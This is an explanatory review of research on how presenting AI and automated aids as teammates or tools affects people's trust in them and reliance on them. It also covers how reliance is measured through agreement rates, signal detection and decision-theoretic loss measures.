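# How teammate framing affects trust in, and reliance on, automated aids and AI systems

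## What teammate framing is, and what trust and reliance mean

Teammate framing means presenting an automated or AI system to its users as a partner, colleague or team member, without changing what the system can do. For example, a software company might give a program a first name, or a manager might add it to the organisation chart. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked why people rely too much on some machines and too little on others. Research on teammate framing examines whether presenting a machine as a teammate changes how much people rely on it, and in which direction.

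Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this on managers in human resources and finance. Each manager had twenty minutes to review up to five documents with errors built in. The human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and the finance managers reviewed budgets. The study varied only what managers were told about who had drafted the documents. Some read that they had made the drafts themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using. Others read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3, your AI employee", a direct report that had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read nearly the same story about a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers. The trial's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, says the trial started in January 2026. The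 draft paper says January 2025, which is probably a mistake.

An aid is an automated or AI system that gives a person information, warnings, advice or finished work. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the aid and can accept, reject or override what it does. ALEX-3 is an aid, and the manager reading its budgets is an operator. The same terms apply to the older cases from cockpits and control rooms.

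### Four ways to frame an aid, and what is not framing

The ALEX-3 wording combines four things that a designer could vary separately. "AI employee" is a label, the word for the aid. The name is a humanlike cue, as a voice, a face or a pronoun would be. The six months on the team are a story, an account of the aid's past or purpose. Its place on the chart as a direct report is an assigned position. Because all four appeared together, this experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. The tool was also new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been in place for six months. That difference has little to do with teams, and a sensible manager might check a newcomer more carefully whatever its title.

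None of the four changes the text of the drafts. Some research with very similar vocabulary does change what the aid does. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, participants supervised four software agents that were looking for targets. The researchers varied how much the agents did. The agents either only detected objects, suggested what kind of target each object was, marked the type for the participant to confirm, or marked it and left the participant to step in if the mark was wrong. Any change in trust there could come from the agents doing different work, so the results don't show a separate effect of the word "teammate".

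Real authority can shift in offices too. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) sorts workplace AI by who holds decision authority and who is accountable. When the AI is an assistant, the worker keeps both. In other arrangements, some or all of the authority moves to the system while the worker still answers for the outcome, which the paper calls "accountability-authority asymmetry". Such a shift changes the aid's decision role (whether it advises, reviews or decides), which gives an operator good reason to treat the aid differently, whereas a new name alone does not.

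In practice firms tend to do both at once. Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" only for an agent with a standardised role in the organisation, which may bring access to data, a set of tasks or some power to act. Their invented example, an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It also matches invoices to purchase orders and schedules routine payments, though a human manager must approve payments before they go out. Without the title and the reviews, it would be the same invoice software with the same permissions. A firm that compared error rates before and after introducing Heath Ledger could not separate the effect of the title from the effect of the software.

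Interviews have the same weakness. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of how designers and developers use large language models, participants mostly called the model a tool when they thought using it was acceptable. These participants also kept the final decision, limited the scope of the task and treated outputs as provisional. The word "tool" may encourage checking, but it seems at least as likely that people who mean to check prefer the word.

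### Where team language for machines came from

According to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, some accounts say research on people working with automated systems began in the 1980s, and much of that research treated the technology as a subservient aid. That view was changing by 2004, when Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of why people rely on machines, cited several writers who expected trust to matter more as computers came to seem less like inanimate tools and more like "animate software agents".

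Aviation and defence took the idea furthest, under the name human-autonomy teaming. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two universities, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pilot who readily trusts an autopilot but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot can verify the autopilot's rigid behaviour but has to believe that the drone will help when needed. In this literature, calling a machine a "teammate" is a claim that it and the human depend on each other, share goals and communicate. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, reserves "teaming" for the closest kind of collaboration, which also involves some social bonding. Even so, Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and an autonomous partner depends on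 human perception, since machines are algorithmic either way.

Companies then began using the word for office software, often without making the same claim. For example, Wiles and colleagues report that Microsoft has marketed autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", the bank BNY Mellon has reported "digital employees" on its payments team, and Amazon has promised "intelligent teammates" with Amazon Connect, its customer-service product. In their survey of 1,261 managers, 31% said that their leadership positions AI as employees or teammates, and 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. The managers were in the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the research. Wiles and colleagues note that the underlying technology is often the same as that of an agent which a person operates directly.

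Interest in teammate framing comes partly from the hope of better performance. Lyons and colleagues expect people and machines together to do better than either alone, especially under uncertainty, and cite novice chess players who beat masters with the help of an intelligent agent. They also expect people's old habits of cooperation to make joint work more fluid. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) describes two human-resources executives who argued at a conference that treating AI agents like real employees raises productivity.

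The worry is that people will bring those habits to a machine that cannot reciprocate them. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws heavily on aviation, reports that teams of humans and software agents coordinate less well than all-human teams. It attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens. In an office, the equivalent is a manager who reads a colleague's draft too courteously and misses the errors.

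### Trust, reliance and calibration

Both the hope and the worry depend on trust, which researchers define in at least two ways. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent may be a person or a machine. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, combines the two by treating a person's willingness as the result of weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. On this account, a manager whose opinion of ALEX-3 stays the same may accept its draft of a lunch rota but refuse its draft of a redundancy plan.

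The attitude sense of trust is more useful for judging a framing because it separates trust from what people do. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid's output, or its silence, determine what one does. Compliance is the part of reliance that involves acting on the aid's warnings or recommendations. A pilot who descends because a collision alarm sounds is complying, while one who carries on because the alarm stays quiet is relying without complying. (Lee and See follow an older usage, from Meyer in 2001, that treats the two as separate categories.) People's attitudes and behaviour can differ. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues from 2002 in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then neglected the automated ones more, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading about which they relied on more.

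Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and they argue that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Designers and managers also choose the framing, so it would be odd to blame only the operator for any distorted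 reliance that follows.

Misuse and disuse describe habits, but in an experiment researchers can count the same failures one decision at a time. Overreliance then means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

Calibration is how well an operator's trust and reliance match what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also want trust to have resolution, meaning that differences in capability produce differences in trust, and to be specific to particular functions and times. For example, a manager might accept ALEX-3's arithmetic but doubt its reading of company policy. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

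Calling a system a teammate gives operators no information about which of its drafts are good, because the label is the same on all of them. If the label simply makes operators more willing to accept the system's work, they will accept more correct work and more faulty work. That might help a team that habitually rejects sound advice and hurt one that already accepts work without checking it. To make operators better at telling correct work from faulty work, the framing would have to change how closely they check it.

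### From framing to checking

In the usual account, teammate framing changes what people expect of the aid, those expectations change how much they trust it, and trust changes how often they follow it and how carefully they check it. Lee and See base most of these steps on Ajzen and Fishbein's older theory from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances allow.

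People can form expectations of a person or machine solely from the category they assign it to. Lee and See point out that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Giving a machine a human title can raise trust in it in the same way. Lee and See warn that people who put automation in the wrong category may form "distorted expectations" of what it can do, and they single out speech that turns a computer into a conversational partner. Some people may also attribute plans or feelings to the aid, which psychologists call mind perception.

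Teammate framing may not affect trust or reliance if the operator does not take it seriously. Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect of the "AI employee" wording on any main outcome. Effects did appear among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, which the researchers explain by arguing that the wording only has an effect when people find the category credible. This is plausible, but these managers were a minority and were not randomly assigned to such firms. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, offers another reason for a weak effect, which is that people tend to see AI as a subordinate whatever its designers call it.

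Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: its performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Calling a machine a teammate gives people little information about its performance or how it works. The label bears mostly on purpose, where trust between people rests on loyalty and good will, which a machine has only through its designers. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 338 works on trust between people, found that reputation and shared closeness were the strongest predictors of trust in experiments. A teammate label offers a little of both. However, only 60 of the roughly 2,185 effect sizes come from experiments, and all of them concern trust between people.

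Early on, knowing what automation is for can be enough for people to trust it. In a 1996 study, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. The description should matter less as they see the automation perform. It can even backfire if it leads people to expect perfection. Lee and See note that people with that expectation may abandon an aid once they find that it errs.

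Trust alone does not determine reliance. Operators who are confident in their own skill often work by hand, and those without time to engage an aid cannot use it, however much they trust it. Workload also strongly affects how well people check an aid. In a 1989 study, people whose only job was to monitor a machine caught almost all of its failures. In a 1993 study, people who had several other tasks and a highly reliable machine missed many, and a repeat with experienced pilots gave the same result. A framing that seems harmless when tested under a light workload could therefore cause harm when operators are busy.

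Framing can also affect checking without changing trust. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the word "employee" changes whom people hold responsible for an error. A spreadsheet's error feels like one's own, but Wiles says in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that someone who starts calling the spreadsheet Steve may come to think that Steve made the mistake. An older experiment is consistent with this idea. In 2000, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump both times. Trust predicted the decision to hand over more strongly for the "machine" than for the "human". One explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine but share the responsibility when they work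 with a person. If so, a manager could trust ALEX-3 no more than she trusts other software and still check its drafts less.

How often operators check an aid also affects how much they trust it. They monitor a highly trusted aid less often, so they may miss its occasional errors and trust it even more. An operator's high trust rating after a month may therefore reflect skipped checks as much as the aid's quality.

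## Measuring whether a framing changed reliance

Trust ratings can mislead, so a study of how a label affects reliance has to measure behaviour as well as attitude. Measures range from asking people how much they trust an aid to counting the errors they miss. Most of the experiments below compared aids with and without explanations, or experts with beginners, rather than testing a teammate label. A study of framing can still use the same measures, and will run into the same problems.

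### Trust ratings

The cheapest measure is a questionnaire. Some researchers ask a single question, such as "Did you trust the aid?", and others use a checklist of statements such as "The system is reliable". People usually answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust ratings can change without a detectable change in behaviour. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people steer a ship around a screen and work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half of the participants also read the reason for each highlight, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for the others, a statistically significant difference. However, they agreed with the aid on 88% of trials,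 against 86% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two groups can report similar trust in an aid but rely on it to different degrees. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), certified airport screeners and students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. Fifteen people in each group had an aid that flagged suspicious bags. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly (4.27 for the screeners and 3.95 for the students), but the screeners followed 76% of the aid's alerts and the students followed 58%. The correlation between a person's trust rating and how often that person followed alerts was −0.06 among the screeners and 0.56 among the students, so trust did seem to matter for the students. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from fifteen students and only twelve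 screeners (the other three had mostly worked with the aid switched off).

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between trust and dependence was, on average, quite low. People also rely on aids for reasons other than trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used the AI anyway because it was always available and wouldn't judge them. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but still used it at two in the morning, when there was no one else to ask. Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, but if convenience drives much of people's reliance, a friendlier label could change how they feel about an aid without changing how much they use it.

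### Agreement with right and wrong advice

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the aid's. It is closer to reliance than a rating is, but it can still mislead. In the ship experiment, participants agreed with the aid on 87% of trials, the same as the aid's accuracy, which looks like perfect calibration. But Patton and colleagues found that participants agreed with the aid on 71% of the trials on which it was wrong. With the aid's help, participants were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

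It is therefore necessary to split agreement into two rates: how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A label can raise both. Suppose that an aid gives advice on choices with two options, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Under a "tool" label, people follow 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Under a "teammate" label, they follow 90% and 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

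Over 100 decisions with an aid that is right 80% of the time, people with the tool label follow 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for 76 right decisions. People with the teammate label follow 72 and reject 8, for 80 right decisions. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, people with the tool label make 72 right decisions (48 correct recommendations followed and 24 wrong ones rejected), and people with the teammate label make 70 (54 followed and 16 rejected).

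| Label | Agreement, aid right 80% of the time | Accuracy | Agreement, aid right 60% of the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 72% | 76% | 64% | 72% |
| Teammate | 84% | 80% | 78% | 70% |

Agreement rises by 12 to 14 points in both cases, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. If p is the share of the aid's advice that is correct, the teammate label raises accuracy by 0.10 × p because people accept more good advice, and lowers it by 0.20 × (1 − p) because they accept more bad advice. The two effects are equal when p is two thirds, so the label improves accuracy only when p is higher than that.

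That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. Paying a fraudulent invoice, for example, may cost a firm far more than delaying a genuine one. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the two labels do equally well when 0.10 × p = 5 × 0.20 × (1 − p), which puts p at about 91%. The aid that is right 80% of the time falls below that threshold, so the tool label now does better. If each wrongly rejected recommendation counts as one unit of harm, the tool label leads to 16 + (5 × 8) = 56 units per 100 decisions and the teammate label to 8 + (5 × 12) = 68, even though people make fewer mistakes with the teammate label.

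All of this assumes that people follow advice at the same rates whatever the aid's accuracy, which is probably false over time. Chavaillaz and colleagues noted that the screeners' 76% was very close to the 75% reliability of the aid's alerts, and they suggest that experienced screeners are better at judging how reliable an aid is. If operators grow warier of a poor aid, the teammate label would do less harm than the example implies. But they can do so only if they learn of its errors, and a manager who approves a faulty budget may not find out for months.

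The example also helps explain why more trust sometimes looks purely beneficial. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock asked 160 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same face, first alone and then with a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more with its help. When an aid is that accurate, being more willing to follow it nearly always improves accuracy, which in the invented example would rise from 79% to 87.5%. The same trust in a system that was right 60% of the time could have made people less accurate. Whether more trust is good depends on how accurate the aid is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

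### Signal detection: judgement and willingness

A rise in both following rates could mean that people have become worse at judging advice, or just that they have become more willing to accept it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. When researchers apply it to advice, accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the two measures are:

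- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is zero when someone follows wrong advice as often as right advice, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion is how much persuading they need to accept advice, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting it.

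For the tool label, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.4) is −0.253, so sensitivity is about 1.10 and the criterion is about −0.29. For the teammate label, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.6) is 0.253, so sensitivity is about 1.03 and the criterion is about −0.77. People tell right advice from wrong almost as well under the teammate label as under the tool label, but they accept advice more readily.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion for accepting advice depends on the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. It also depends on how often the advice is right. In the standard version of the theory, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p × k, divided by the sensitivity d′, where p is the probability that the advice is right and k is the cost of following wrong advice relative to that of rejecting right advice.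 With a sensitivity of 1.10 and equal costs, the best criterion is about −1.26 for an aid that is right 80% of the time, so even people with the teammate label are too reluctant to accept its advice. For an aid that is right 60% of the time, it is about −0.37. People with the tool label come close to this, while those with the teammate label accept too readily. If following wrong advice costs five times as much as rejecting right advice, the best criterion for the 80% aid is about +0.20, and people with either label accept too readily.

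*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI recommendations shifted people's criterion without significantly changing their accuracy. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present among sixteen words. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw plain recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone (their criterion was 0.19 lower), and adding an explanation widened the gap to 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. This criterion isn't quite the one in the example, because a hit here was a theme that people spotted, not advice that they accepted. Still, a team that compared two labels on accuracy alone could miss a similar shift.

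### Switching from one's own answer

Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that people often reach the same answer as the aid on their own. On two-option choices, someone who is right 70% of the time and never looks at the aid will still agree with an 80% accurate aid about 62% of the time. This may partly explain why the airport screeners followed so many alerts. They probably saw most of the guns themselves, since their sensitivity to weapons was almost the same with the aid (2.33) as without it (2.29), whereas the students' rose from 1.15 to 1.49.

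Researchers can measure reliance by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then counting how often they switch. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this procedure. Like the plain agreement rate, the plain switching rate includes cases where people accept a wrong answer. Ten of the studies therefore used relative AI reliance, a measure Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Of the cases where people were wrong at first and the aid was right, it is the share in which they switched to the aid's answer. Its companion, relative self-reliance, is the share in which people kept their answer, of the cases where they were right at first and the aid was wrong.

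The invented example can be extended to show how this works. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on their own, that their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, and that they never abandon an answer that the aid confirms. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, 100 decisions then look like this:

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer matches the aid: tool label | Final answer matches the aid: teammate label |
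|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the teammate label, relative AI reliance rises from 33% to 67%, while relative self-reliance drops from 86% to 57%. The tool-label figures are close to how people actually behave. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). The AI was right 77% of the time, so people lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that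 people relied on the advice too little and were poor at telling good advice from bad. A label that made people more willing to take advice could help with the first problem.

The bottom row of the table matters for comparing studies. When a person and an aid make the same mistake, the traditional definition counts it as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because nobody can tell whether the aid had any influence. Under the tool label, the traditional measure of overreliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If only the cases where the person started out right are counted, it is 2 out of 14, or 14%. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used each approach and two used another scheme. Two papers could therefore report very different levels of overreliance from identical behaviour, so it is important to check which definition each study used before comparing their numbers.

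### Measuring reliance by what it costs

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person sides with the aid when the two disagree. They take the appropriate level to be that of an ideal decision-maker who always backs whichever side is more likely to be right. They argue against judging each decision in hindsight, because a person who follows good odds and is unlucky has not relied on the aid inappropriately. Counting mistakes also treats a near toss-up the same as a case in which the aid was clearly more likely to be right.

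In the table above, the person and the aid disagree 38 times, and the aid is right in 24 of those cases. Someone who always knew which was right would therefore side with the aid in 63% of disagreements. People side with it in 26% under the tool label and 58% under the teammate label, so both groups underrely, but the teammate label brings people closer to the ideal. If the aid were right only 60% of the time overall, the ideal would fall to 39%, and the teammate label would move people past it, from 22% to 52%.

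Guo and colleagues then turn these gaps into lost performance. Their baseline is the better of the person alone and the aid alone, which is 80% here. Their benchmark is the ideal chooser, who would score 94%. To separate the sources of loss, they imagine a perfect chooser who has to side with the aid exactly as often as the real person did. Under the tool label this chooser would score 80%. The 14 points between that and the benchmark are reliance loss, which comes from siding with the aid too rarely. Real people score 76%, and the other 4 points are discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions. Under the teammate label, reliance loss shrinks to 2 points and discrimination loss grows to 12. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, so that they can compare experiments.)

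Discrimination loss triples even though sensitivity barely changed, because people who rarely side with the aid have few chances to do so when they shouldn't. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one kind of loss will probably affect the other. The 94% benchmark is optimistic, because real people don't know in advance who is right. For real data, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound.

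Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two published experiments. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, people answering law-school admission questions relied on the AI more than they should have, and the original paper suggested that this was why explanations had not helped. The reanalysis found that excess reliance caused little of the loss in performance, and that most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. A label can do little more than change people's general level of trust, which would not have helped much there. In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser gained little from having a human involved. Almost anything that makes people follow the aid more will look like an improvement in a task like that, so it would be a poor place to test a teammate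 label.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Guo and colleagues analysed data from Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, and found that people's reliance was closer to the appropriate level when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Someone reviewing an AI's draft in an office sees the draft first, so a two-step experiment might understate how much a label encourages overreliance in ordinary use.

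### Silence and missed errors

When an aid gives warnings, researchers can calculate compliance as the share of alerts a person acts on, and reliance on silence as the share of all-clears a person accepts. In the baggage experiment, where the aid displayed "No target" when it found nothing, screeners accepted 96% of the all-clears and students accepted 88%. A framing could affect the two rates differently. An operator who thinks of an aid as a watchful colleague may respond to its alerts as before but look less carefully when it gives no alert. Chavaillaz and colleagues could not have detected that kind of overreliance because their aid never missed a weapon. Detecting it requires an aid that sometimes misses targets.

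When an aid produces finished work, such as a budget or a job description, there may be no separate recommendation to accept and no first answer to compare it with. Researchers can instead plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds, as Wiles and colleagues did with their managers. They should also count how often reviewers "correct" sound passages, because someone who marks everything as wrong will find every error. Both rates can be calculated for the invented example by subtracting the rates of following the aid from 100%. If each recommendation were a passage in a draft, reviewers with the tool label would catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 20% of the sound passages, while reviewers with the teammate label would catch 40% and wrongly change 10%.

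Because good aids make few errors, it is hard to measure precisely how often people catch them. In the ship experiment, each participant had 16 trials with the aid, which was wrong on only about two of them. On those trials, 74% of the people who had read explanations followed the aid, compared with 68% of the others. The difference was not significant, but with so few trials the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Adding more errors gives more data, but it also makes the aid less accurate than the one people will actually use, and participants may notice and become more careful.

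It can also be unclear what counts as an error. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks with one right answer, where a person either accepts or rejects the advice. But a job description can be slightly too vague, or fine for one team and wrong for another, and a manager may keep half of a paragraph and rewrite the rest. Planting errors avoids this problem only when the errors are unambiguous, such as a column that does not add up. A study that uses only such errors won't show whether reviewers have also become less critical of mediocre work.

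## Choosing a label: tool, support or teammate

The label for an aid is the easiest part of its presentation to change, and several research groups have varied it in experiments, with results that appear to conflict. Calling an aid a "teammate" made people trust it more in some experiments, made it seem less useful in another, and had no measurable effect in others. Participants also had very different tasks, with some working alongside a partner and others reading about an imaginary one and filling in a questionnaire.

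### Working with a tool or a teammate

Two laboratory experiments at George Mason University compared changing the label with a more substantial way of building a team. Walliser (2017) first reported them in a dissertation, *Social Interactions With Autonomous Agents*. Shaw (2022) describes what are evidently the same experiments in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force.

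In one study, sixty people played Strike Group Defender, a US Navy training game about defending a group of ships from incoming missiles. For half of the players, the partner was a person who worked for the researchers and sat at a second computer. For the other half, nobody sat at the second computer, and the players believed that software was running it. Some players in each half read that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. The others read that they should consider the partner a tool, which they could direct or bypass during the game.

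Players with the teammate instructions gave higher ratings on six of ten measures, namely trust, cohesion, confidence, interdependence, shared goals and perceived similarity. The other four, which included role clarity and the quality of information, did not differ significantly. None of the ten ratings depended significantly on whether the partner was a person or software. Walliser reports better teamwork behaviour under the teammate instructions, but the players did not score significantly higher in the game. With thirty people under each instruction, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only large differences, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

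The instructions also changed more than the label. They included a rule about how to play (a player may bypass her partner) and a goal (the best team performance). A firm that only renamed its software might see a smaller rise in ratings.

In the other experiment, sixty people did something with their partner before playing the same game. Some played a cooperative version of Tetris. Others completed an online exercise in which they set goals and clarified each partner's role. The people who did the exercise gave higher ratings on nine of the ten measures and also scored higher on all three measures of performance. Shaw concludes that calling an interaction teamwork may not be enough, and that exercises which improve the social side of the partnership may be necessary. (Shaw's text also says that people with a software partner outscored those with a human one, but the key to the table of scores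 gives the opposite order.)

Setting goals and dividing up roles also gives people a plan, which could raise their scores in a missile-defence game even if they felt no closer to the partner. The comparison with Tetris rules out the idea that any shared activity would have worked as well, but it can't separate the effect of planning from that of bonding. For someone deciding how to introduce a system, the explanation matters less than the result. An exercise about the work improved performance, and an instruction to see the partner as a teammate did not detectably do so.

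*Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest live experiment, in which 778 people worked online, in real time, with a commercially available large language model on a task where person and model depended on each other. The researchers presented the model either as a tool or as a teammate. People trusted it significantly more when it was presented as a teammate, and wrote to it in more positive terms. Even with the labels, their previous experience with AI predicted what they thought of it.

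With a sample this large, a statistically significant difference can be small. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would have been significant, which is a small effect by the usual conventions in psychology. Flathmann and colleagues conclude that presenting a highly capable AI as a teammate can improve perception and interaction. The ratings and the tone of the messages reasonably support that conclusion, but they don't show whether people's reliance became any more appropriate.

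### Reading about an AI teammate

The less favourable results come from people who had not yet worked with the system. In two studies, *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found that calling the AI a tool instead of a teammate slightly improved people's sense of job security and their willingness to adopt it. People accepted an AI that shared responsibility equally with humans, but their perceptions, including of job security, generally worsened as its responsibility grew. Presenting the AI's abilities as something that coworkers or the person's own past experience could confirm reduced the harm.

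Job security isn't part of trust as Lee and See define it, because an employee can be sure that a system works well and dislike it for that reason. A questionnaire that measures only trust would miss this reaction.

In *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*), Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) tried to explain why a label would affect acceptance. Their explanation is mind perception, which they divide into agency (planning, setting goals and acting for reasons) and conscious experience (emotions and sensations). Both differ from reliability, since a grammar checker can be very reliable without anyone thinking it has its own goals.

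The researchers argue that "teammate" suggests a mind because scholars who define AI teammates tend to require one. They usually look for autonomy, and often something like motivation, warmth or altruism. The word "tool" doesn't imply these qualities, but people who share the scholars' assumptions should infer them when they hear an AI called a teammate.

The researchers measured acceptance using the technology acceptance model and two kinds of trust. The model, a standard framework from 1989, covers whether people find a technology useful and easy to use, and whether they intend to use it. The two kinds of trust come from McAllister's 1995 work on trust in colleagues. Cognitive trust is a judgement that someone is competent and dependable, while affective trust is a sense that they care about you. The researchers expected agency to raise cognitive trust and the technology ratings, and conscious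 experience to raise affective trust.

Their first experiment (the second of three studies) involved 485 undergraduates at two universities in the southern United States. Each student imagined working in a team that a newcomer was about to join. The newcomer was either a human or an AI, and the researchers called it either a "teammate" or a "support". They chose "support" over "tool" because people don't normally call a human colleague a tool.

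On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support. The 0.33 difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label made no significant difference to ratings of the AI's conscious experience, which were low either way (2.73 and 2.56). It also didn't change how students saw the human newcomer, who scored close to 6 on both agency and conscious experience. This is tentative evidence that a label affects beliefs about machines more than beliefs about people, probably because students already knew what a human colleague was like.

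The last study tested the stronger contrast with 505 undergraduates, who read about an AI joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". This time the teammate label raised ratings of both agency and conscious experience. It also had an effect the researchers had not expected.

### How one label can raise and lower acceptance

Harris-Watson and colleagues split the label's effect on acceptance into parts, using a method called mediation analysis. For usefulness, ignoring conscious experience for the moment, the split looks like this:

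total effect = direct effect + (effect of label on agency × effect of agency on usefulness)

The product in brackets is the indirect effect. It was positive because the teammate label raised agency ratings, and students who saw more agency in the AI found it more useful. The direct effect is the difference in technology ratings between students who read different labels but gave the same agency rating. It was negative for all three technology ratings.

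| Rating | Indirect effect, through agency | Direct effect of "teammate" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The figures are points on the questionnaire's scale. The sums are simple additions that omit a separate path through conscious experience. They fit the plain correlations, in which the label had no significant relationship with two of the three ratings. On this analysis, the label had two effects that partly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the correlations might conclude that it had none.

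Harris-Watson and colleagues call this inconsistent mediation. They suggest that "teammate" triggers something besides mind perception, such as worry about one's job, citing earlier work by Flathmann's group. They also suggest that the label may clash with what people think of the AI. They measured neither, and the negative direct effects did not appear consistently across their studies.

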